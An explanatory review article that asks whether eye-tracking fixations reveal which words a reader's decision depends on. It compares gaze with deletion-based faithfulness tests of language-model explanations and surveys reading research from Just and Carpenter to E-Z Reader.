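# Do human eye fixations show which information a decision depends on?

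## What fixations are, and what it means for a decision to depend on information

Eye tracking measures where a person's eyes point and how long they stay there. Psychologists have long used it to study reading. *A beginner's guide to eye tracking for psycholinguistic studies of reading* (Schotter and Dillon, 2025) traces this work back to Javal, who observed in 1878 that the eyes jerk from place to place along a line of text instead of gliding. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have used these recordings to compare what people looked at with the parts of a text or image that supposedly account for a model's output.

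Suppose a person reads a film review and decides whether the reviewer liked the film, while an eye tracker records which words she looks at. A language model classifies the same review as positive or negative, and a separate procedure explains the model's output by giving each word an attribution, a score meant to measure how much that word contributed. Researchers then compare the attributions with the eye-tracking data and rate the explanation higher the more closely the two match. A match may show only that the explanation looks sensible to people. It may also show that the explanation picks out the words the model used, but that conclusion assumes both that the person's gaze reveals which words her own decision depended on and that the model's output depends on the same words.

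Published work often assumes that fixations show which information a decision depends on. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) covers three families of image-recognition network. It tests maps of the pixels important to each network against "human eye-tracking ground truth" and describes the results in terms of how faithful the maps are as explanations.

### Fixations, saccades and reading times

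People move their eyes because they see sharply in only a small area. In *Eye movements and attention in reading, scene perception, and visual search*, Rayner (2009) divides a line of text into the fovea, the central 2 degrees of vision, where sight is sharpest; the parafovea, which extends to about 5 degrees on either side and is much blurrier; and the periphery beyond. These borders are a convention, since acuity falls off continuously, according to *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* (2014). In *OneStop*, Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025) recorded 360 people reading newspaper articles. Each letter on their screen took up about a third of a degree, so the fovea covered roughly six letters at a time.

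A fixation is a pause between two fast eye movements, called saccades. Readers take in visual information during fixations and little or none during saccades. Fixations in reading typically last 200 to 300 milliseconds, though the average in OneStop was 192. Single fixations range from about 50 to 600 milliseconds. In English, a saccade usually moves the eyes forward seven to nine letters and lasts 20 to 35 milliseconds. Between 10 and 15 per cent of saccades go back to an earlier word.

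Some researchers define a fixation less neutrally. *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?* (2018) collects definitions from the literature, including Salvucci and Goldberg's description of fixations as "pauses over informative regions of interest". Defining fixations this way assumes the point in dispute, because whether a viewer's eyes paused on a region is a separate fact from whether that region informed her decision.

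Three measures summarise the fixations on each word as a number. Gaze duration is the total time of all fixations on a word before the eyes first leave it. Total reading time also includes any later fixations on the word. In OneStop, these averaged 215 and 307 milliseconds for the words that readers fixated, and readers skipped 36 per cent of words altogether. Relative fixation duration is a word's total reading time divided by the total for the whole text, which puts slow and fast readers on the same scale. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare readers with language models. For images, researchers smooth the fixations into a density map, which gives more weight to the places where the eyes stayed longer.

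Suppose the whole review is "Really not that bad". A reader fixates "Really" for 200 milliseconds, skips "not", then fixates "that" for 180 and "bad" for 240. The reader then goes back to "that" for 170 and returns to "bad" for 210. The gaze duration of "bad" is 240 milliseconds, and its total reading time is 450. All the fixations together last 1,000 milliseconds, so the relative fixation durations are 0.20 for "Really", 0 for "not", 0.35 for "that" and 0.45 for "bad".

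### Testing dependence by removing information

A decision depends on a piece of information if removing or changing that information would change the decision or its probability. A recording of one person reading one text does not show what that person would have decided with different information, so testing for dependence requires removing or changing the information.

Testing whether a person's decision depends on a word takes some planning, because people can't unread the word. Reading researchers usually write two versions of a sentence and show each participant only one. Schotter and Dillon describe how experimenters balance the lists so that every participant sees equal numbers of sentences in each condition and never sees the same sentence twice. If readers of "Really not that bad" call the review positive and readers of "Really that bad" call it negative, the decision depends on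 "not", regardless of where they looked.

A model is easier to test because we can rerun it on an altered text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed two now-standard measures of this kind in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text collections for testing explanations. Let *x* be the full text, *y* the model's verdict, *r* the words the explanation highlights, and *p* the probability the model assigns to *y*.

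Comprehensiveness = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x* without *r*)

Sufficiency = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *r* alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the model receives the text without the highlighted words. A large drop means that those words mattered. Sufficiency is the drop when the model receives only the highlighted words. Despite the name, a lower value is better, because it means the highlighted words were enough to bring the model to nearly the same verdict.

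Suppose a model gives "Really not that bad" a 0.80 probability of being positive. With invented but reasonable probabilities for the shortened texts, the results for three possible highlights are as follows.

| Highlighted words | Reader's share of looking time | *p* without them | Comprehensiveness | *p* from them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
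| that, bad | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| not, bad | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

The reader spent 80 per cent of her looking time on "that" and "bad", so an explanation that highlighted those two words would agree best with her gaze. But the model would reach the opposite verdict from those words alone. Given only "not" and "bad", it produces almost the original probability. Deleting only "not" reverses the verdict, even though the reader never fixated on that word.

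The table also shows why one deletion measure is not enough. Comprehensiveness ranks "that, bad" above "not, bad" because deleting both halves of the negation leaves "Really that", which is neither positive nor negative. The effect of deleting two words is not the sum of the effects of deleting each. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) notes that heat-maps over a text assume its parts contribute independently, without endorsing that assumption. Similarly, if a review repeats itself by calling a film both superb and brilliant, deleting either word may change nothing, although deleting both would. Some fragments are also so unlike ordinary writing that a change in the output may partly reflect their oddness. Deletion tests are therefore imperfect evidence of dependence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes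 that all such tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model's output depended on. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people find convincing or would point to themselves. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a program that learns from human-written explanations to justify another model's predictions in text. Its output will tend to sound right because it learned from explanations people wrote, but nothing in its training ties the text to what those predictions depended on.

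They also argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to comparing the explanation with a correct answer supplied by people, because a model's mistakes also need explaining, and a faithful explanation of a mistake may well point to words that no sensible person would choose.

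*There is More to Attention* (2025) treats maps of human fixations as the ground truth for explanations of image models. It argues that plausibility should take precedence over other criteria because explanation maps are meant for people to interpret, and adds that plausibility measures still give some insight into the model's decision. Prioritizing plausibility is a defensible choice of goal, but the claim that it gives insight into the decision is empirical and risky to assume. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

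DeYoung and colleagues measured both properties on the same film reviews, using one classifier and several methods of scoring its words. They measured plausibility against rationales, the parts of an input that a person marks as the evidence for an answer, with a score from 0 to 1 for how well each method ranked the marked words above the rest. Attention weights, the numbers inside the network that set how strongly each word feeds into its summary of the text, agreed best with the human marks, at 0.417. LIME, a method that runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simpler model to the results, scored 0.280, barely above the 0.259 for random scores. On comprehensiveness, averaged over deletions of between 1 and 50 per cent of the text, LIME did better, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. The two methods were almost level on sufficiency. The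 choice between attention and LIME would therefore have depended on whether they were judged by agreement with people or by the effect of deletion.

When the task was to check factual claims against source texts, however, LIME did better on both agreement with people and faithfulness. Agreement may therefore accompany faithfulness in some tasks but not others, and only a separate test of faithfulness can show whether it does. Such a test can measure faithfulness by degree. Jacovi and Goldberg think that no explanation will ever be strictly faithful, and prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

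Rationales were the usual human reference before gaze, but marking them takes time. Brandl and colleagues note that the results also lean towards whatever the annotation guidelines ask for and vary with the annotators. Gaze seemed to offer a less deliberate reference, because people do the task as they normally would while their eye movements are recorded. It is cheaper only when recorded with an ordinary webcam, because laboratory eye tracking costs at least as much as marking rationales. However, people who mark rationales are at least trying to identify what supports the verdict, even if they do it badly, whereas people whose gaze is recorded are not asked to do so.

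### Three ways in which looking and dependence separate

In simple experiments, people can attend to one place while looking at another, but Rayner argues that in complex tasks such as reading, attention is mostly where the eyes are or has just moved ahead to where they will land next. Fixation times also vary reliably with properties of the words. This evidence links gaze to attention, but attending to a word is different from relying on it. A record of looking can differ from what a decision depends on in three ways: people may look at information they do not use, use information they do not look at, or look longer at information because it is hard.

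In ordinary reading, people can be expected to look at words they don't use. Rayner reports that readers fixate about 85 per cent of content words, the nouns, verbs and adjectives that carry most of the meaning. The film reviews in the ERASER collection average 774 words and punctuation marks. A reader will fixate most of the plot summary and the names of the cast, though much of this could change without altering her view of whether the reviewer liked the film. In the four-word review, "Really" got a fifth of the looking time, but a reader would very probably reach the same verdict from "not that bad".

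The word "not" is an example of the opposite case. Readers fixate words of two or three letters only around a quarter of the time. On a screen like the one in OneStop, when a reader fixates the middle of "Really", the word "not" lies between about 1.4 and 2.4 degrees to the right, outside the fovea but well within the parafovea. Schotter and Dillon report that readers process a skipped word to some extent during the fixation before it, though how deeply remains unclear. The skipped word still has zero fixations in the record. Many skipped short words matter little, but some reverse the meaning of a sentence.

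Difficulty can also increase the time a reader spends on a word, whether or not the word matters to the decision. The eye-mind assumption holds that the eyes stay on a word for as long as the mind is processing it. Even if that were exactly right, a word could need a lot of processing and have no bearing on the decision. In OneStop, each additional letter added about 13 milliseconds to a word's total reading time, other things being equal, and rarer and less predictable words also took longer. On that estimate, an actor's ten-letter surname would be read for about 76 milliseconds longer than the word "dull" because of its length alone, a difference equal to a quarter of the average total reading time. Position also affects reading time, because readers tend to pause at the ends of sentences, where "bad" happens to be.

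A line of research uses reading times to measure how hard a text is to process. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025), for example, treats longer reading times, less skipping and more backward saccades as signs of difficulty. Reading times therefore cannot be used to measure importance without further work, because they may reflect difficulty instead. Schotter and Dillon warn against tying any one eye-movement measure to any one mental process, and they advise researchers to control for word length, frequency and predictability unless the experiment is about them. Relative fixation duration, which divides fixation time by the total for the text, does not control for these properties. It removes the difference between slow and fast readers, but long, rare and surprising words still get a larger share of the time.

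## Reading times on single words: the eye-mind assumption and its first test

Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter, psychologists at Carnegie-Mellon University, named the eye-mind assumption and gave it its best-known defence in *A Theory of Reading* (1980). They wanted to know whether the time readers spend on a word reflects the mental work it requires, not which words a reader's decision depends on. Anyone who treats gaze as a record of what readers relied on has to assume at least that time on a word reflects this work.

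### Predicting gaze duration from the properties of words

Fourteen undergraduates read 15 passages from the science and technology sections of *Newsweek* and *Time*. *Real Reading Behavior*, by Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter, gives the passages' length as about 140 words and reprints one on how flywheels store energy and why they break apart if they spin too fast. The students read normally but without going back, and their recall was tested afterwards.

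Just and Carpenter averaged the gaze duration of each word over the 14 readers, counting zero for anyone who had not fixated it. They then fitted a multiple regression, an equation that predicts gaze duration by adding up contributions from a word's properties:

Predicted gaze duration = *a* + *b*₁ × (number of syllables) + *b*₂ × (rarity) + …

They used 17 properties, including whether the word was new to the reader, whether it began a line or ended a sentence, and what role it played in the sentence. Each extra syllable added 52 milliseconds, so readers would look at a three-syllable word for 104 milliseconds longer than at an equally common one-syllable word. Rarer words also took longer. The equation accounted for 72 per cent of the variance between words in average gaze duration.

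Just and Carpenter interpreted these numbers using two assumptions. Under the immediacy assumption, readers try to identify a word, choose its meaning, settle its grammatical role and connect it to what came before as soon as they meet it, even at the risk of error. Someone who hears "The old train the young" will interpret "old" and "train" before hearing the rest, and may have to revise. Under the eye-mind assumption, the eyes stay on the word until this work is done. If both assumptions hold, the gaze duration of a word measures how long that word took to process, and the coefficients show how much time each kind of processing added.

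### The case for the two assumptions

If readers instead stored up several words before interpreting them, or moved their eyes on before they had finished interpreting a word, a difficult word should also lengthen the gaze on the next one. Just, Carpenter and Woolley (1982), in *Paradigms and Processes in Reading Comprehension*, looked for this spill-over in the eye-tracking data. A word's own length and frequency explained 23.8 per cent of the variance in how long readers looked at it, while those of the previous word explained 0.4 per cent.

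They also tested whether the pattern was just a by-product of how eyes move. Ten students read the same passages on a screen where dashes hid the words. Each button press uncovered the next word and turned the previous one back into dashes. The students read much more slowly than ordinary readers, but they too spent longer on long words, rare words, words that introduced a topic, and words at the ends of sentences. The average time per word correlated at 0.57 with the gaze durations from the first study. Since a similar pattern appeared when students advanced by pressing a button, something about the words themselves must have been slowing people down.

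A result from another laboratory seemed to conflict with their account. Juola, Ward and McNamara had presented texts one word at a time at a uniform rate and found no apparent loss of comprehension, which suggested that readers may not need to linger on hard words. Just and colleagues thought this implausible because reading times vary so systematically, and they suspected that the comprehension test was too coarse to detect missing details. In an earlier experiment with six-word sentences shown at 62 milliseconds a word, people had correctly reported only about four of the words. That rate is far faster than normal reading, so the experiment shows that readers need some minimum time per word, but not whether they need to divide their time among words as they do.

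This is good evidence that gaze duration responds quickly to the properties of words. It is weaker evidence that gaze duration captures all the processing, because the study had no independent measure of processing to compare it with. For example, Thibadeau and colleagues report that most theories of sentence comprehension predict heavy processing at the main noun of a phrase, where the reader has to combine the meanings of the modifiers before it. After allowing for word length, they found that readers looked at these nouns for no longer than at the adjectives. Readers may do no extra processing at the noun, or they may do it without looking longer. The gaze data favor the first explanation only if we already accept the eye-mind assumption.

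### How much of gaze duration is the number of fixations?

Kliegl, Olson and Davidson (1982) published the first detailed reply, *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes*. They argued that Just and Carpenter's statistics mixed up the demands of language with the limits of eyesight. If a reader's first fixation lands near one end of a long word, the letters at the other end are blurred, and she often makes a second fixation there. Each fixation lasts about as long as a single one would have, so the gaze duration nearly doubles. Readers also often take in very short words without fixating them, and these words enter the average as zero. Both patterns make gaze duration rise with word length, even if long words take no more thought than short ones.

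To see how much this mattered, they had six people read the opening of Camus's *The Plague* and analysed 1,192 words. Their regression, which was like Just and Carpenter's but used fewer properties and counted length in letters, explained 49 per cent of the variance in average gaze duration. They then repeated the regression on parts of the data.

| Words included | Variance explained |
|---|---|
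| All words | 49% |
| Words with at least one fixation | 16% |
| Words with exactly one fixation | 5% |
| All words, with the number of fixations held constant | 11% |

The regression therefore mostly explained whether readers fixated a word at all and whether they fixated it more than once. The properties of the words explained very little about how long a single fixation lasted.

The analysis also could not separate the effects of the properties from each other. When Kliegl and colleagues entered word length first, it explained 45 per cent of the variance and frequency added 3. When they entered frequency first, it explained 33 per cent and length added 9. Long words tend to be rare, so whichever property is entered first accounts for the variance the two share. A coefficient such as 52 milliseconds a syllable therefore depends heavily on which other variables are in the equation.

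Averaging across readers made the problem worse. Kliegl had earlier run a simulation that scattered fixations semi-randomly over a text, using realistic saccade lengths but no information about the words. Long words still received more fixations because they take up more space. The correlation between word length and gaze duration was 0.47 when he averaged two simulated readers and 0.77 when he averaged eight. Just and Carpenter, who counted length in syllables, reported 0.67 for 14 real readers. Their full equation explained 72 per cent of the variance in the averaged data, but only about 36 per cent for individual readers.

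The reply also has limits. It used only six readers, and Camus's prose contained few of the unfamiliar technical terms that had produced some of the longest gazes in the original study. Holding the number of fixations constant probably removes some real effects of language, since a reader may look twice at a rare word because she has trouble recognising it. Kliegl and colleagues accept this, and still found small effects of frequency after controlling for length. Just and colleagues' button-pressing experiment seems to support both sides. The effects of length and frequency remained when readers could not skip words, but they were about half as large as in the eye-tracking data, as we would expect if skipping had caused part of them.

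### Processing after the eyes have moved on

A year before *A Theory of Reading*, McConkie, Hogaboam and colleagues (1979) described the "eye-mind lag problem" in *Toward the Use of Eye Movements in the Study of Language Processing*. If a reader needs 300 milliseconds after seeing a word to work out its meaning, the eyes will have made one or two more fixations by then, and any difficulty will lengthen the time spent on another word. How serious this is depends on the kind of processing. They found that readers looked at an ambiguous word for 36 milliseconds longer when the sentence required its less common meaning, so readers seem to choose a meaning almost at once. They knew of almost no evidence on later steps, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or how a sentence relates to an earlier one.

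Reaching a verdict is one of these later steps, and some of the best evidence that it happens after reading comes from Just and Carpenter themselves. In *The role of eye-fixation research in cognitive psychology* (1976), people judged whether a sentence such as "The plus is not North" matched a picture. The computer displayed only the sentence or only the picture, depending on where they looked, so each could be timed separately. Negative sentences took about 350 milliseconds longer to judge than affirmative ones, but only 57 of those milliseconds were spent reading the sentence, and the other 293 were spent comparing it with the picture, after the eyes had left the word "not".

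McConkie and colleagues describe a similar result. People read that a salesman had approached a customer, then judged whether a second sentence, written in either the active or the passive voice, was true. When the second sentence was true but in the passive, people read it more slowly the first time and then took 298 milliseconds longer to answer after finishing that reading. An eye tracker can record where people look during the interval before they answer, but nothing links that interval to any particular word.

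Memory causes a different kind of mismatch. Anderson, Bothell and Douglass (2004) taught people facts about persons and locations, such as which person was in which place, and varied how many facts went with each. In a later recognition test, reported in *Eye Movements Do Not Reflect Retrieval Processes*, people made more and longer gazes when the person or the location came with many facts. But the number of facts about the location lengthened gazes at the person as much as gazes at the location, and the reverse was also true. The order in which people looked at the two did not matter either. A long gaze at the person's name therefore indicated that someone was having trouble remembering, but not whether the person or the location was the cause.

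These findings do not rule out a close link between gaze and word recognition, the process that the eye-mind assumption describes best. Judging a film review also depends on combining words and drawing on memory, and gaze is much more weakly linked to those processes.

### Mindless reading

The eyes can also keep moving when the reader is processing very little. Most people have reached the bottom of a page and realised that they took in none of it. Psychologists call this mindless reading, and they study it by interrupting readers to ask whether their minds had wandered, asking them to report lapses themselves, or planting errors in the text to see whether they notice.

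An attentive reader looks longer at rare words than at common ones. When the reader's mind wanders, this difference usually shrinks, because the timing of fixations depends less on recognising each word. But the eyes still move along the lines in fixations and saccades, and each word still has a reading time. The relative fixation durations also still add up to one, as they do for a reader who understands every sentence.

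Kliegl's simulation suggests that such a record could even look sensible. The simulation placed fixations without any knowledge of the words, but long words still received more fixation time, and averaging over several simulated readers strengthened the pattern. Researchers who use gaze as evidence of how people reached a decision therefore need a separate check that the readers were paying attention, such as a comprehension question. A correct answer still would not show that they attended to any particular word.

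### Length, frequency and predictability

Later researchers settled on three main predictors of reading time, which *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* refers to as the "big three": a word's length, its frequency in the language, and its predictability in context. They usually measure predictability with surprisal, which they calculate from the probabilities that a language model assigns:

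Surprisal of a word = −log₂ *p*(word | preceding words)

A word with a 1 in 2 chance of coming next has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a 1 in 1,024 chance has a surprisal of 10 bits.

A word's length usually affects its reading time more than its surprisal or rarity does. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) compared the three effects in people reading Spanish. Other things being equal, a word one standard deviation longer than average had a total reading time 0.27 standard deviations higher. The corresponding figures were 0.087 for surprisal and 0.066 for rarity. The surprisal of the previous word also had an effect, about a quarter as large as that of the word's own surprisal, so there is some spill-over from one word to the next.

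Together the three explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in gaze duration in an analysis of another collection, cited in *To Words and Beyond* (2026). That is about as much as Just and Carpenter's 17 properties explained, although Kliegl and colleagues' warning applies to any such figure that rests on averages across readers. Many analyses also leave out the words that readers skipped, so their results describe how long people look at a word once they look at it. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (2024) started with 2.5 million data points from OneStop and kept fewer than 1.2 million, after removing unfixated words, words with punctuation and several other groups.

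*Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) comes closer to an experiment. The researchers used a model of reading times to steer a language model towards text that would be quicker or slower to read, then recorded people reading the results. The steering worked, but for native speakers, differences in word length and in how widely known the words were fully explained the change in reading time, so changing the vocabulary is enough to change how long people look at a text.

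All three properties reflect difficulty, and none depends on the decision the reader has to make. Suppose one person reads a review to find out whether the critic liked the film, and another reads it to find out who directed the film. The director's name matters only to the second reader, but its length, frequency and surprisal are the same for both. Their goals may well change how they read, but that would be an effect of the task in addition to the effects of these three properties.

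Surprisal measures how much information a word gives about what the text contains, but that information may be irrelevant to the reader's decision. An unusual surname can have a surprisal of 14 bits because almost any other name could have appeared instead, and still have no bearing on whether the critic liked the film. Readers also look at words that tell them almost nothing new. McConkie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could guess the word "popcorn" more than 85 per cent of the time after "buttered", but less than 15 per cent of the time after "adequate". Readers fixated it in 98 per cent of cases when it was predictable and 96 per cent when it was not, and predictability shortened their total time on it by only 23 milliseconds.

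### Why looking time often seems to track importance

In ordinary text, the more important words also tend to be harder to read. Kliegl and colleagues note that the words that carry the main ideas are usually longer and less frequent. In the science passages, readers fixated 83 per cent of content words and only 39 per cent of function words such as "the" and "of". If a review calls a film "a disappointing effort", its verdict depends mostly on "disappointing", which is also the longest word in the phrase and one of the less common. Looking time would identify the right word in this case, but word length alone would identify it too.

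Just and Carpenter also found that important parts of a passage, such as topics and definitions, took longer to read than minor details. Readers later recalled 53 per cent of the topics and 31 per cent of the details. Some of the extra reading time remained after the regression controlled for word length and frequency. But the students took a memory test after every passage, and Kliegl and colleagues suspect that they learned to study the words that carried the main ideas. The result is evidence that gaze can respond to what matters for a task, but it does not establish how much of the looking time in an ordinary eye-movement record reflects that response.

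Statistical correction only partly solves the problem. A researcher can subtract the reading time predicted from a word's length, frequency and surprisal, and treat the remainder as a sign of importance. But when important words are also long and rare, this subtracts some of the effect of importance too. Kliegl and colleagues could not separate the effects of length and frequency for the same reason. A fairer test would use sentences in which the important word is short and common.

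### A sentence that turns on "not"

Take the one-sentence review "I would not recommend Fitzgerald's documentary." Suppose that gaze duration, for a reader who fixates every word, follows this equation:

Gaze duration in milliseconds = 150 + 8 × letters + 10 × rarity + 3 × surprisal

A word's rarity is the base-10 logarithm of how many times more common "the" is than that word. In a hypothetical test of dependence, separate groups of people read the sentence with one word removed and judge whether the review is negative. With the full sentence, the probability of a negative judgment is 0.95. All the numbers, including the coefficients, are illustrative, but the direction of each effect follows the research.

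| Word | Letters | Rarity | Surprisal | Predicted gaze duration (rank) | Probability of "negative" without the word | Drop (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 172 ms (6) | 0.95 | 0.00 (6) |
| would | 5 | 1.5 | 6 | 223 ms (4) | 0.93 | 0.02 (4) |
| not | 3 | 1.0 | 3 | 193 ms (5) | 0.04 | 0.91 (1) |
| recommend | 9 | 3.5 | 4 | 269 ms (3) | 0.70 | 0.25 (2) |
| Fitzgerald's | 11 | 5.0 | 14 | 330 ms (1) | 0.94 | 0.01 (5) |
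| documentary | 11 | 4.0 | 5 | 293 ms (2) | 0.92 | 0.03 (3) |

The director's name has the longest gaze duration, but deleting it has the second-smallest effect. "Not" has the second-shortest gaze duration, but deleting it reverses the verdict. The rank correlation between gaze duration and the effect of deletion is 0.03, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders).

If the director had a four-letter name with a rarity of 3 and a surprisal of 10, its predicted gaze duration would be 242 milliseconds. The name would fall from first to third in looking time but would be just as relevant to the verdict.

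The equation doesn't include any extra time a reader might spend on "not" because negation is hard to process. In Just and Carpenter's 1976 experiment, negation added 57 milliseconds to the reading of the whole sentence, part of which was presumably spent reading one more word. Even if all 57 milliseconds went to "not", its gaze duration would rise only to 250 milliseconds, less than the time spent on "recommend", "documentary" or the director's name.

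## Words that readers use without looking at them

The equation for the Fitzgerald review assumed that readers fixate every word, but they skip more than a third of them. To find out what readers learn about a word before fixating it, or without ever doing so, psychologists track a reader's gaze and have a computer change the text on the screen during a saccade, when people take in almost nothing. Readers seldom notice the change.

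### Changing the text during reading

In the moving-window method, readers see normal text only in a window around the point they are fixating. The window moves with their eyes, and a computer replaces each letter outside it with an x or another letter. Experimenters vary the window's width to find the smallest one that still allows normal reading. This window shows the perceptual span, the region from which readers take in useful information. Rayner puts the span for English at three or four characters to the left of fixation and 14 or 15 to the right. In Hebrew, which is read from right to left, the span extends farther to the left. Enlarging the outer letters to compensate for blur does not extend the span, so the limit seems to come from attention rather than eyesight.

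Most of the useful information beyond the fixated word comes from the next word. When similar-looking letters replace those in all the other words, people read about 10 per cent more slowly and don't notice anything odd. Showing one more word to the right removes nearly all of the slowdown.

The boundary method tests what readers learn about a single word before looking at it. The experimenter places an invisible line just before a target word. Until the eyes cross it, the target's position holds a preview, which may be the target itself, a different word or a string of random letters. The saccade across the line triggers the switch to the target, so the eyes always land on the target. Readers spend less time on the target after a correct preview than after a wrong one, typically by 30 to 50 milliseconds. Researchers call this difference the preview benefit, although *Prediction in reading*,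 a review of research on predictability, notes that part of it arises because misleading previews slow readers down.

Readers certainly pick up letters and sounds in advance, but it is less settled whether they also pick up meaning. In 2009, Rayner saw no strong evidence that they do in English. A preview of "tune", for example, did not speed up the reading of "song". *Prediction in reading* concludes that readers do take in some meaning. In *Readers can identify the meanings of words without looking at them*, Fennell and Schotter (2019) used a preview and a target that both made sense when the reader reached them, and varied the plausibility of the sentence afterwards. If readers had absorbed only the target, a later clash with the preview should not disrupt their reading. From the pattern of backward eye movements, they concluded that readers can identify a word's meaning from the preview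 alone.

Another experiment shows how much ordinary reading relies on the next word. People read quite normally when each word vanishes 50 to 60 milliseconds after their eyes land on it, and their eyes stay longer on the blank space if the vanished word was rare. But when the next word vanishes too, they read less well.

### Which words readers skip

Length has the most influence on whether readers skip a word. They skip most words of two or three letters but almost none of eight or more. Readers fixate only about 35 per cent of function words, a much smaller share than for content words, largely because function words tend to be short.

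Hahn and Keller (2016), in *Modeling Human Reading with Neural Attention*, report fixation rates by part of speech for the Dundee corpus, which contains eye-movement recordings of ten people reading 20 newspaper texts. These readers fixated 80 per cent of nouns, 79 per cent of adjectives and 67 per cent of verbs, compared with 45 per cent of determiners such as "the" and 37 per cent of conjunctions. The share of readers who fixated a word correlated at 0.66 with its length, −0.61 with the logarithm of its frequency and 0.51 with its surprisal.

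These correlations seem to conflict with Rayner's conclusion that predictability affects skipping more than frequency does, but as with reading times, the simple correlation for frequency includes some of the effect of word length. Predictability has a modest effect even in experiments designed to show it. In a Dutch study by Drieghe and colleagues, readers skipped predictable words nine percentage points more often than unpredictable ones, a difference the researchers considered among the largest that context can produce.

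Whether a reader fixates a word also depends partly on where their eyes happened to land earlier in the line. Readers are more likely to skip a word when the previous fixation was close to it, and more likely to fixate it when they skipped the word before. Hahn and Keller's figures imply that the Dundee readers fixated roughly 52 per cent of words that followed a fixated word and 76 per cent of words that followed a skipped one.

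Rayner describes a direct test by Fisher and Shebilske of whether skipped words matter. They recorded people reading a passage, deleted every word those readers had skipped, and gave the rest to a second group, who had difficulty understanding it. This shows that the fixated words alone were not enough. It doesn't show that any particular skipped word mattered, because all of them were removed at once, and a passage without its short words is hard to read partly because its grammar is broken.

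Readers tend to fixate longer than usual just before and just after skipping a word, so some of the time they spend processing it seems to be recorded as time on the neighbouring words.

### Skipping "the" where it does not fit

Readers may skip a word without having worked out how it fits the sentence. In *Processing the in the parafovea*, Angele and Rayner (2012) gave 60 students sentences such as "She was sure she would ace all the tests", in which a three-letter verb followed a context that ruled out an article. Until the reader's eyes crossed a boundary in the sentence, the verb's position held the verb, a random string or "the". These are the results for the half of the students who read in ordinary lower case.

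| Preview | Skipped the verb | Looked back from the next word |
|---|---|---|
| ace | 29% | 10% |
| fda | 25% | 17% |
| the | 51% | 30% |

Students skipped the misplaced "the" about as often as they skipped a correctly placed "the" elsewhere in the sentences (53 per cent). But after a preview of "the", they took about 107 milliseconds longer to get past the following word, including rereading. They may have identified "the" and then failed to fit it into the sentence. Or they may have recognised just enough of it to move on, and gone back because they had missed the verb. Angele and Rayner also found that readers skipped the word before the verb slightly more often when "the" came next, a sign that they sometimes noticed the misfit early.

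Later experiments gave conflicting results about how far this extends. *Word Skipping in Chinese Reading* describes an English study in which people skipped "dim" more often when the preview was "dog", a more common word that didn't fit the sentence. But it also reports that, with longer words, Brothers and Traxler found readers were more likely to skip a preview that fitted the grammar, such as "suggest", than one that didn't, such as "bedroom". Perhaps readers skip very short, common words as soon as they recognise them, and take more account of context when a word is longer.

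Spanish articles carry more information than "the" because they agree with the noun in gender and number. Serrano-Carot and Angele (2026), in *Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement*, showed readers previews such as "el mesa" in place of "la mesa" ("the table"). In their first experiment, with 24 participants, the mismatch changed how often readers skipped the article by less than three percentage points, with no credible evidence of an effect. Readers did spend more total time on the noun after a mismatch, so the preview had registered at some level even though it didn't affect the decision to skip.

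### How the E-Z Reader model skips a word

E-Z Reader, a computer model of eye movements, accounts for skipping by letting attention run ahead of the eyes. Reichle, Pollatsek and Rayner, in *Using E-Z Reader to Simulate Eye Movements in Nonreading Tasks*, divide the recognition of a word into two stages. The first is a familiarity check, a quick sign that the reader is about to recognise the word. The second is full identification, which gives access to its meaning. The average length of the first stage is:

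Familiarity check in milliseconds = 104 − 3.5 × ln(frequency) − 39 × predictability

Frequency is how often the word occurs per million words, and predictability is the proportion of people who can guess it from the sentence so far. Fully identifying the word takes a further 34 per cent of the time this formula gives.

The two stages trigger different events. When the familiarity check ends, the model's simulated reader starts to plan a saccade to the next word. Planning takes 150 milliseconds on average, and the plan can still change during the first 125. Meanwhile, the simulated reader finishes identifying the current word and then takes 25 milliseconds to shift attention to the next one. The familiarity check on that word then begins, before the eyes have moved. If it finishes while the plan can still change, the simulated reader cancels the planned saccade and aims beyond that word instead.

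If the eyes are on an unpredictable word that occurs 300 times per million, its familiarity check takes 84 milliseconds and its identification another 29. Attention therefore reaches the next word 54 milliseconds after planning began. The table shows what happens next on average, excluding the extra time that blur adds.

| Next word | Familiarity check | Finished, from start of planning | Result |
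|---|---|---|---|
| Rare (1 per million), unpredictable | 104 ms | 158 ms | Fixated |
| Common (5,000 per million), unpredictable | 74 ms | 128 ms | Fixated, narrowly |
| Common, predictability 0.5 | 55 ms | 108 ms | Skipped |
| The same word, guessed | 0 ms | 54 ms | Skipped |

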